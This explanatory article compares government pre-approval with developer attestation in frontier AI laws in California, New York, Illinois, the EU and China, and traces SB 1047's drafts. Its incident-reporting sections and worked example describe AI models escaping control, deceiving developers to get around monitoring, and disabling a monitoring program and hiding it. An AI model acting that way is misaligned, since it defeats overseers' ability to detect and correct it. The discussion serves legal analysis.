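# Government Pre-Approval and Developer Attestation in Frontier AI Law

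## What do pre-approval and attestation mean?

Pre-approval and attestation are two ways for a law to make AI companies answerable for the dangers of their most capable models. Under pre-approval, a company may not train, use or release such a model until a public authority approves. Under attestation, the company makes a formal statement about the model's risks and its own safeguards, proceeds without waiting for approval, and faces penalties if the statement was false. American lawmakers have debated the choice since 2023, and by late 2026 bills in Congress and in California proposed several intermediate arrangements.

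### Which models and which harms

Both kinds of rule apply to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. That definition is too vague for a statute, so legislatures use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, any further training of an existing model counts towards the total. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to, so its duties can start before there is a finished model to examine. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are classed as "large" and have heavier duties.

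Computation is a rough measure. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, noted that high-quality data and new algorithms can also bring a model up to the state of the art. A dangerous model could therefore, in principle, fall below the threshold.

The harm at issue is "catastrophic risk", which has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary use. California defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes job losses and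 biased hiring decisions, however widespread.

### Four questions that separate the two

Pre-approval is also called pre-clearance, licensing or approval regulation. In *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for such a regime, pre-approval means that a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator explicitly approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The United States already regulates new drugs and new aircraft designs this way. California's law uses attestation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims.

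Pre-approval and attestation differ in who judges whether the model is safe enough, when they judge it, whose evidence they rely on, and what happens if the government says nothing.

Under pre-approval an official makes the judgment, while under attestation the developer makes it, usually by its own criteria. An approval has to come before the step it covers, whereas officials normally scrutinise an attestation afterwards, if at all. Anderljung and colleagues similarly contrast enforcement that penalises non-compliance after the fact with licensing, which they call a more preventative approach.

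Pre-approval, like attestation, relies on the developer for much of its evidence. In the plan that *Certified Safe* sets out, the regulator writes a list of requirements while the model is in training, the developer plans experiments to meet each one, and the regulator verifies the results. The two systems differ in what happens when evidence is missing. If nobody has a reliable test for some dangerous ability, a developer seeking approval has failed to make its case and must wait, whereas a developer under attestation can report the tests it did run and carry on.

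The clearest of the four tests is what happens when the agency does not respond. A developer must wait under pre-approval but may proceed under attestation. American drug law has worked both ways. *50 Years*, an anniversary article by Clarke from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recounts that before 1962 a company could sell a drug 60 days after filing with the agency, provided the agency did not object. Congress then extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold. The 1962 law also raised the standard of evidence, but changing the effect of the agency's silence was enough to turn one mechanism into the other. When an overworked agency misses its deadline, a bad product can reach the market under the old rule, while a good one is delayed under the new rule.

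Anderljung and colleagues point out that a licence can cover either a company or an activity. A company with a general licence may still be the only one to assess each new model, so a licensing regime can include a good deal of attestation.

### The forms in between

The mildest intermediate form is the filing requirement, a duty to send the government a document before or after acting, without having to wait for a decision. When the document is due first, this is easy to mistake for an approval requirement. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amended text of the state's RAISE Act, forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement has to list only the company's names and addresses, its principal owners and three contacts. The section requires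 no test results and provides for no decision on the model's safety. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or when ownership or other details change, instead of filing one for each model. The penalty for not having a current statement on file is $1,000 a day.

Safety information goes into a separate transparency report, which California and New York both require developers to publish "before, or concurrently with" a model's release. A developer can therefore publish the report and release the model at the same time, without any official having read the report.

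A third-party audit adds an outside body that checks whether the developer meets a standard. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The act requires each large developer to write a safety framework (its own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk) and to follow it, so a good part of the audit checks whether a company has kept its own promises. A yearly audit can also come months after a model's release.

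An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whom the state assigns to work inside a developer. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, December 2026) reported that California lawmakers wanted independent safety auditors stationed at the companies building the most advanced models. An evaluator on site could watch staff make decisions and would have less need to reconstruct them from records later. The developer would still control those decisions unless the law added a power to intervene.

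That power to intervene is a stop power, which lets an official or a court halt a model's training, use or release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September 2026 Senate draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. Blocking a model can have the same outcome as refusing an application, since the model stays off the market either way. But with a stop power the government has to notice the danger, assemble a case and act in time, whereas a licensing office only has to withhold approval. Officials can rarely intervene in time without filings or audit reports, so a stop power usually needs one of the milder forms beside it. The drug rule before 1962, for example, combined a filing, a waiting period and a power to object.

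| Form | Who judges safety | When | Whose evidence | If the government says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The developer | Before or at the step | The developer's | The developer proceeds |
| Filing requirement | The developer | Before or after the step | The developer's | The developer proceeds once it has filed |
| Third-party audit | The developer, with an auditor checking against a standard | At intervals, such as yearly | The developer's records and the auditor's own checks | The developer proceeds |
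| Embedded evaluator | The developer, with an assessor on site | Continuously | The developer's records and what the assessor sees | The developer proceeds |
| Stop power | The developer, unless an official or court overrules it | Before or after the step | Whatever the government can gather | The developer proceeds |
| Pre-approval | A public authority | Before the step | Largely the developer's, which the authority verifies | The developer waits |

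### Where a gate can stand

A gate is a point that a model may not pass without permission. It can come before training, before the developer uses the model internally, or before public release.

A regulator that must approve a model before training has to rely on forecasts, because there is no model yet to test. In *Certified Safe*, the regulator would grant a "Training Authorization" based on the model's details, a timeline, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and a check of the agreed safety and security measures. One argument for requiring approval this early is that a trained model can be stolen. It is essentially a single computer file of numbers, called weights, and whoever steals the file has in effect the same model as the company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. One current bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would require approval at this stage. Wilkins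 (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that under the bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the permits companies need to work on "advanced" AI, and the department's secretary could define the term.

Public release is the more familiar point for a gate, since the product then exists and an examiner can test it, much as with a drug. But the developer may already have used the model extensively by then. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the transparency report is not due while only the developer's staff are using the model. Large developers do have to send the state periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that a company's most capable systems typically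 spend weeks or months in internal use before release, and that GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023, spent roughly six months. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product.

This matters more because models were doing a large amount of developers' research by 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that developers acknowledge running tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) at a time to speed up their research, and that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. It adds that the year's first real-world incidents of loss of control, all of them bounded, originated in internal deployment. A check at public release may come too late for such incidents.

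*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) summarises a further worry, that once AI systems play a growing part in designing and training their successors, capabilities could rise explosively, to the point where people can no longer understand or audit what is happening. The model with the largest consequences might then be one that no customer ever uses. Anderljung and colleagues raised part of this concern in 2023, observing that internal use blurs the line between development and deployment and that a developer might never intend to release some models broadly.

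Even so, a gate before internal use is the hardest of the three to build. Lorica (2026), who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, considers it more practical, at least in principle, to require evaluation of internal models before they help develop their successors than to ban self-improving AI outright (*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*). But he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. He also asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, and a gate would raise the same problem of definition. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company, first among the challenges to its own scheme, and outsiders have few ways to detect it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found that current external assurance, meaning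 independent, evidence-backed checks on whether a company's controls work, largely did not cover the risks of internal use before release.

### What a developer can attest to

The value of an attestation depends on what the developer has stated. The developer may attest to a fact ("we ran this test"), to compliance ("we followed our framework") or to a judgment ("the remaining risk is acceptable"), and some of these are much easier to prove false than others.

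Statements of fact are the easiest to check. Test logs and the people who ran a test can usually confirm whether it took place and what the score was. A true statement can still mislead, for example if the developer tested an earlier and weaker version than the one it released. California's rule can apply to such cases because it covers materially misleading statements as well as false ones.

To disprove a statement of compliance, an investigator has to compare the company's conduct with its framework, so the result depends on how the framework is worded. If it rules out release above a certain test score, the investigator can check whether the company released a model that exceeded that score, but a promise to "take results into account" is nearly impossible to breach. SB 53 requires large developers to cover certain topics but lets them set the thresholds, and they may revise the framework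 as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Under pre-approval, the developer would no longer decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer's statement that the risk is acceptable is also the hardest to prove false. Honest experts can read the same test results and disagree about how likely a disaster is, or about how much likelihood the public should bear. There is also no common standard for this judgment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how developers could apply their criteria for accepting risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. SB 53 also exempts any statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. To challenge such a judgment, a state attorney general would probably need internal messages showing that the company did not believe it, or evidence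 so one-sided that no reasonable developer could have reached the same view.

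## Do current frontier AI laws require government approval?

Neither the European Union nor any of the three American states with frontier AI laws requires an official to approve a model before its developer trains, uses or releases it. The developer judges the risk itself, publishes or files certain documents, and goes ahead. China makes companies wait for a review before opening a chatbot to the public, but the reviewers mainly examine political and other sensitive content and hardly look at catastrophic risk.

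In early December 2026, only California's law was in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper client note, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (law firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties in Illinois begin a year later.

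### What the three states require

New York and Illinois adopted California's two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model and $500 million in yearly revenue for a "large" developer.

It is unclear how many companies this covers. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, relies on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, only three models exceeded the computation threshold by these estimates: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That is probably an undercount, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York, although Anthropic has no model on the list. Outsiders may also not know for months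 that a company has begun a training run large enough to bring it under the laws.

In practice, a company determines for itself whether it is covered. California's legislature seems to have recognized this as a problem. The text in AGORA directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who meets them. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold would require a new law.

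Developers below the revenue line have few duties. When they release a frontier model, they must publish a transparency report, but it need only list the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could therefore train a model above the threshold and release it without publishing a risk assessment. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

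A large developer has to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a copy of the main California provision, lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the company would treat a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it would then apply, its protection of model weights and its use of outside assessors. Another topic is how the company reviews its assessments when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". This is the closest the three laws come to requiring a check before internal use, and the company carries out the check itself.

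New York's wording is slightly stricter and leaves less room for generalities. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them. But no official in any of the three states has to agree that the framework's thresholds are sensible, or even read it before it takes effect.

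By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report that also summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the reports from the start of 2027 but the framework only from 2028, so for a year developers will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require. Companies that already have a framework for California will presumably use that one.

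| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| What a large developer publishes | Framework; transparency report by the time of release | Framework; transparency report by the time of release | Framework; transparency report by the time of release; redacted audit report |
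| What it files regularly | Summaries of risk assessments from internal use | The same summaries; a disclosure statement every two years | The same summaries; a disclosure statement every year |
| Where it files | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
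| Official who must approve a model | None | None | None |

The summaries about internal use are a state's main way to learn about a model before the public does. They are due every three months unless the developer arranges another schedule. In California the developer specifies the alternative, while in New York the office has to agree to it, and the Illinois text also refers to the agency's agreement. The New York and Illinois laws require an official's consent to a developer's plans only for this reporting schedule. The summaries are confidential. Because none of the three laws prescribes a particular test, they cover only assessments that the developer chose to make or had promised in its framework.

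Incident reports have firmer deadlines. In California, developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In New York and Illinois, they have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in all three states have 24 hours to report it to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police.

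The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, however. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury. Theft of a model's weights would therefore not qualify if nobody had yet been hurt. The definition also includes one kind of incident that requires no injury or catastrophe, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might have to report such deception long before release.

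A report does not oblige the developer to stop in any of these cases. State officials must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to other parts of government. The public will see only anonymised totals, in yearly reports that begin in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Registration in New York and Illinois

Illinois has copied New York's requirement that large developers keep a current disclosure statement on file, almost word for word. Both states also require these developers to pay their share of the cost of administering the law. Because developers must file and pay to operate there, the requirement resembles a licence when read quickly.

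The difference shows in what makes a developer's conduct unlawful. If a company has filed a correct statement and paid, the disclosure requirement does not stop it from releasing a model that its own staff consider reckless, although the company might be breaking its framework. If a company with a harmless model forgets to renew its statement, it is in breach, and the state can fine it for each day of delay.

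The New York statute gives the office no stated power to reject a complete and accurate statement. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. It may penalize a developer that fails to file, after notice and a hearing, but the section does not provide for an order to shut down the model. The law also lacks grounds for refusal and a way for applicants to appeal, both of which a licensing office would need.

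The office could still make registration more demanding. It decides the form of the statement and may require more information in it. It may also make rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. But these powers all concern information, and it would be hard to interpret them as allowing the office to withhold permission. Giving it that power would probably take a new statute.

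New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 included one, but CSIS found no kill switch requirement in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

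New York is still setting up its register. Its Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An office at this stage can keep a list of companies and receive their reports, but checking the safety of each frontier model before release would need a technical staff that New York has not begun to assemble.

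### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and "high-risk" systems, which are AI products for particular sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. Accounts of the Act often confuse the two sets of rules. The rules for high-risk systems include a formal check before sale, which people sometimes mistake for government approval of frontier models.

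The EU AI Act regulates frontier models as general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also designate smaller ones. According to Epoch AI estimates that CSIS uses, around fifteen models were between the European and American thresholds in May 2026, so the EU covered about six times as many models as the US states did. The Act also covers a broader range of risks, including large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights.

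Article 52 of the Act requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can reject that argument. If it does, the duties for models with systemic risk apply, but the provider can still release the model.

Those duties are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. CSIS notes that the Act words them broadly and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Most of the leading American developers signed in 2025, though Meta declined.

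A signatory writes a safety and security framework, much like the one California requires, and gives the AI Office access to it within five business days of adopting it. For each model, it also prepares a "model report" setting out the risk assessment, the safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should have this report by the time the model goes on the market, but if it considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. An approval system could not work this way, because the office would receive much of the evidence after the model's release.

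The AI Office receives more information than the American states do. California's officials can read the same summary as the public, whereas the AI Office gets the fuller reasoning behind the decision to release a model. The Code also expects outside evaluators to examine the model, unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. CSIS recounts that industry thought this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The evaluators' work can delay a release, but they cannot veto it, and neither can the AI Office at that stage.

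The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act apply after a model is released. The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and its timetable allowed the Commission to begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and fine the provider. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. By late 2026, the EU therefore had a power to stop frontier models that no American state has given its regulators.

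The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a "conformity assessment" before putting the system on the market. This is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. Some biometric systems need a "notified body", an independent certifier that a national authority has designated. AI that forms part of a product such as a medical device follows the rules for that product, which often require a notified body too. When a notified body is required, the company has to wait for a certificate, though usually not from a government department.

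These duties were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal did not change when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin. A frontier model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful. If a company builds a hiring tool on one, the conformity assessment covers the tool.

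### China

China's rules come closest to pre-approval. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in 2023. The measures require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which in practice means almost any chatbot open to the Chinese public.

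In practice this is pre-approval, although it is written as a filing requirement. Regulators have treated registration as a condition of opening a generative service to the public, so a company that gets no answer cannot launch publicly. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which examines the documents and tests the model before the central office makes the final decision. The article on assessment and filing does not state that the company has to wait for an answer, and under the older rules on recommendation algorithms, to which it refers, a company files within ten working days *after* its service begins.

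The 2023 measures set no time limit for the review, and companies have commonly waited several months. The search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, in the first group of services to receive clearance. Part of that delay occurred because the rules did not take effect until mid-August. Later developers who build an app on a model that has already been cleared can usually just register the app with the local office.

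The plainest description of what the reviewers look for is in a technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, which a national standard has since replaced. It lists 31 risks under five headings. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the political system. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The developer must assemble at least 2,000 test questions. In a random sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

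The same 2024 document does mention catastrophic dangers. It urges developers to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive people, copy itself, or be used to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no pass marks for these dangers. A model could indirectly give expert help to a bioterrorist and still score well on a bank of questions about politics and discrimination.

China's measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without registering it. China's system shows that a government can require companies to get permission before launching AI products, and that several hundred services can pass through such a review. It provides little evidence on whether officials could judge catastrophic risk, because assessing it has not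 been their main task.

### One model from training to release

Suppose an American company has $2 billion in yearly revenue and staff in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. It plans to begin a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in January 2028, and the laws are as they stood in December 2026.

Before the run starts, the company needs a published framework for California and a current disclosure statement in New York and Illinois. It can send the two forms, pay its shares of the costs and begin the same day, without waiting for a reply from anyone. At a steady pace, a 100-day run would pass the European threshold on the fourth day and the American one on the thirty-fourth. Neither date matters much, because the company knows the size of the run in advance. It is already a frontier developer under the state laws, and if it intends to sell in Europe, its two weeks for notifying the Commission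 have probably begun.

The training run finishes in April, and the company's researchers start using the model to write code and plan experiments. The company's framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model extensively in-house. If the framework promises that certain tests will come first, the company must complete them before that use begins. If it doesn't want to wait, it can revise the framework and publish its reasons afterwards. Every three months, it sends the states a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The first summary could arrive in July, about three months after the researchers started using the model.

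If a company's model disables a monitoring program during ordinary work and hides what it has done, and the company concludes that this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company must report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. It may keep the model running in the meantime unless its framework rules that out. If someone copies the model's weights but no one is injured, the theft is not a critical safety incident under the state definitions. The European Code requires a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so the EU could learn of the theft while California and New York do not.

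The company chooses to release the model in September. On release day, it publishes its transparency report, sends its model report to the European AI Office and makes the model available. An outside evaluator may have caused delays in August, if the framework or the Code called for one. No official in California, New York, Illinois or the EU has to review the company's documents before the release. The Commission can open an inquiry the same day and may eventually require the company to withdraw the model, but customers can use it until then. During the year, an auditor will check whether the company has complied with Illinois's requirements.

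Once the high-risk rules apply, a European customer that builds the model into software for ranking job applicants will have to assess that software before selling it, but can do the assessment itself. A maker of medical devices that wants to use the model for diagnosis may have to wait for a notified body to assess the device. Both delays affect the product that contains the model, while the model itself has been on sale since September.

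A Chinese company with an identical model would have had fewer reports to send before release, since the 2023 measures don't cover training or internal use. To open the model to the public as a chatbot in September, it would first have to submit its security assessment and test results to the provincial office, answer any questions, and perhaps retrain the model to refuse more prompts. It could not launch until the Cyberspace Administration made a decision, but its engineers could keep using the model as they had since April.

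## Why did earlier proposals include pre-clearance, and why was it dropped?

Some members of Congress have wanted to make American developers get permission as well. In 2023 two senators published an outline for a licensing law, and later federal proposals would have required a government evaluation of a finished model before its release. None became law. In every draft of California's SB 1047, the developer made the safety decision and did not need government approval, though many people remember it as a licensing bill. Amendments in 2024 removed most of the state's power to fine a developer before anyone was hurt, along with a proposed state office that would have received sworn certificates.

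### The case for licences in 2023

The best-known call for licensing came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which would itself have needed a licence. In May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any project above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. His written testimony was less definite because it suggested "licensing or registration requirements", and a company can register without anyone assessing its model.

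California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) later quoted Altman's testimony that OpenAI had spent the months before GPT-4's release evaluating, testing and improving it. An official review during that time might have delayed the release only slightly. The same review would be a much heavier burden for a company that releases a new model every few months.

Other witnesses at Altman's hearing also made proposals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the one for new drugs, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying models. A month earlier, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the country needed a licensing regime to protect national security. He wanted the government to be able to stop developers from sharing models above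 a certain size freely around the world, and to require guarantees of security before deployment.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies developing models like GPT-4, or AI for sensitive uses such as facial recognition, would have needed a licence from an independent oversight body. The licence would have required them to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework did not specify whether the body would also approve each new model or license only the company.

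The paper by Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest argument for acting before release, based on three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unpredictably, and its developer may not notice them. Once a model is in wide use, it is hard to stop people from misusing it. Models can also spread quickly to people who run them outside the developer's control and without its safeguards.

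The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023 illustrated the third problem. Meta had offered the model to approved researchers, and about a week later anyone could download the weights from the internet. A regulator could have fined Meta, but the fine would not have retrieved the copies. Penalties after the fact work best when someone can still repair the damage or withdraw the product, and neither may be possible with a leaked model. Because theft and internal use can both happen before release, some supporters wanted the licence to cover development as well.

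These are strong reasons for testing a model early, but weaker reasons for giving an official a veto. The case for a veto also depends on believing that developers will misjudge the results or act against them. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, but they presented licensing as one option, alongside a supervisory authority that could find and punish violations. They warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the contributors, although the paper notes that being listed did not mean endorsing all of it.

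The first problem also weakens the case for a licence. If a developer's own staff cannot reliably find a dangerous ability, an examiner with less time and less knowledge of the model may not find it either. The examiner could refuse every application in doubt, which would amount to a ban, or approve models on weak evidence and give the public unearned confidence. Jeremy Howard, a researcher who gave feedback on the paper, raised a different objection in a July 2023 reply. He argued that restricting who may build and share powerful models would concentrate power in the few companies and governments that kept access to them.

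### What happened to the idea in Congress

The Biden administration chose reporting over licensing. Its October 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government about training runs and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues made the clearest proposal for true pre-approval in April 2024. Under their framework, a developer would have needed a licence to release a frontier model, and the licence would have determined how widely the developer could share it. The licence might have allowed open release of a low-risk model but limited a riskier one to vetted customers. In December 2024 Romney and others introduced a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department. He was about to retire, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks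 later.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and barred developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have had to hand over what the department asked for, but they would not have needed a good test result to release a model, so the bill did not require pre-approval. The department was to use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

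By then Altman had changed his position. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI. Matheny had used competition with China as a reason for controlling models, but it had become a common argument for releasing them quickly.

### SB 1047, draft by draft

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in February 2024. The 8 April version centred on a "positive safety determination", a finding that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on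 critical infrastructure.

Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make this finding. It could if it expected the new model to be no more capable than an existing one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A developer that made the finding would send a certificate with its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology, and could then begin training.

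If the developer could not make the finding, it could still train the model, but it needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety and security protocol specifying the tests it would run. After training, it would test the model and try again to make the finding. If it still could not, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless it judged that an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

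A coalition of opponents led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the draft a "catch-22", because a developer had to judge a model safe before training it and could not judge it without training it. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill only required a developer to determine *whether* it could make that finding. The committee expected that most developers could not make it before training and would proceed under the precautions. The committee read the text correctly, but the bill was easy to misread because it asked for a sworn statement about a model that did not yet exist.

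The timing of the second certificate is better evidence that the state was not meant to approve anything. A developer that made the finding after training had up to 90 days to certify it, and the deadline could fall as late as 30 days after the model went into wide use. The Division would review developers' annual certificates, publish summaries and advise the attorney general about possible violations, but the draft gave it no power to reject a certificate.

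The Division could also have required difficult tests of every developer without ruling on any model. Developers without a positive safety determination had to "implement all covered guidance", including the Division's own, and their protocols had to meet any further criteria it set.

In its 5 June form, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer claiming it now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, which under the draft did not mean full or practical certainty. Developers without the exemption already had to certify their compliance every year. The June text expressly put that certificate, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, under penalty of perjury.

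Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed to abolish the exemption. It agreed with the Chamber of Commerce that developers could not sensibly assess a model before it existed but, unlike the Chamber, concluded that every developer above the threshold should assess its model before using or releasing it. The committee also noted that the bill only required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which arguably meant they only had to try. It replaced this with a flat prohibition. It also weakened the Division by requiring developers to "consider" official guidance rather than implement it.

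The same set of amendments contained the nearest thing to pre-clearance in the bill's history. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before using a model commercially or releasing it. If the auditor had not responded, the developer would have had to wait. The Division would have accredited the auditors, so the state would have chosen who could give permission without giving it itself, much as the EU does with notified bodies for some high-risk products. Yet the committee insisted in the same document that the bill did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". A later summer version, the California Legislature's *SB1047*, replaced the certificate with an annual audit from 2028, which would not hold up a release.

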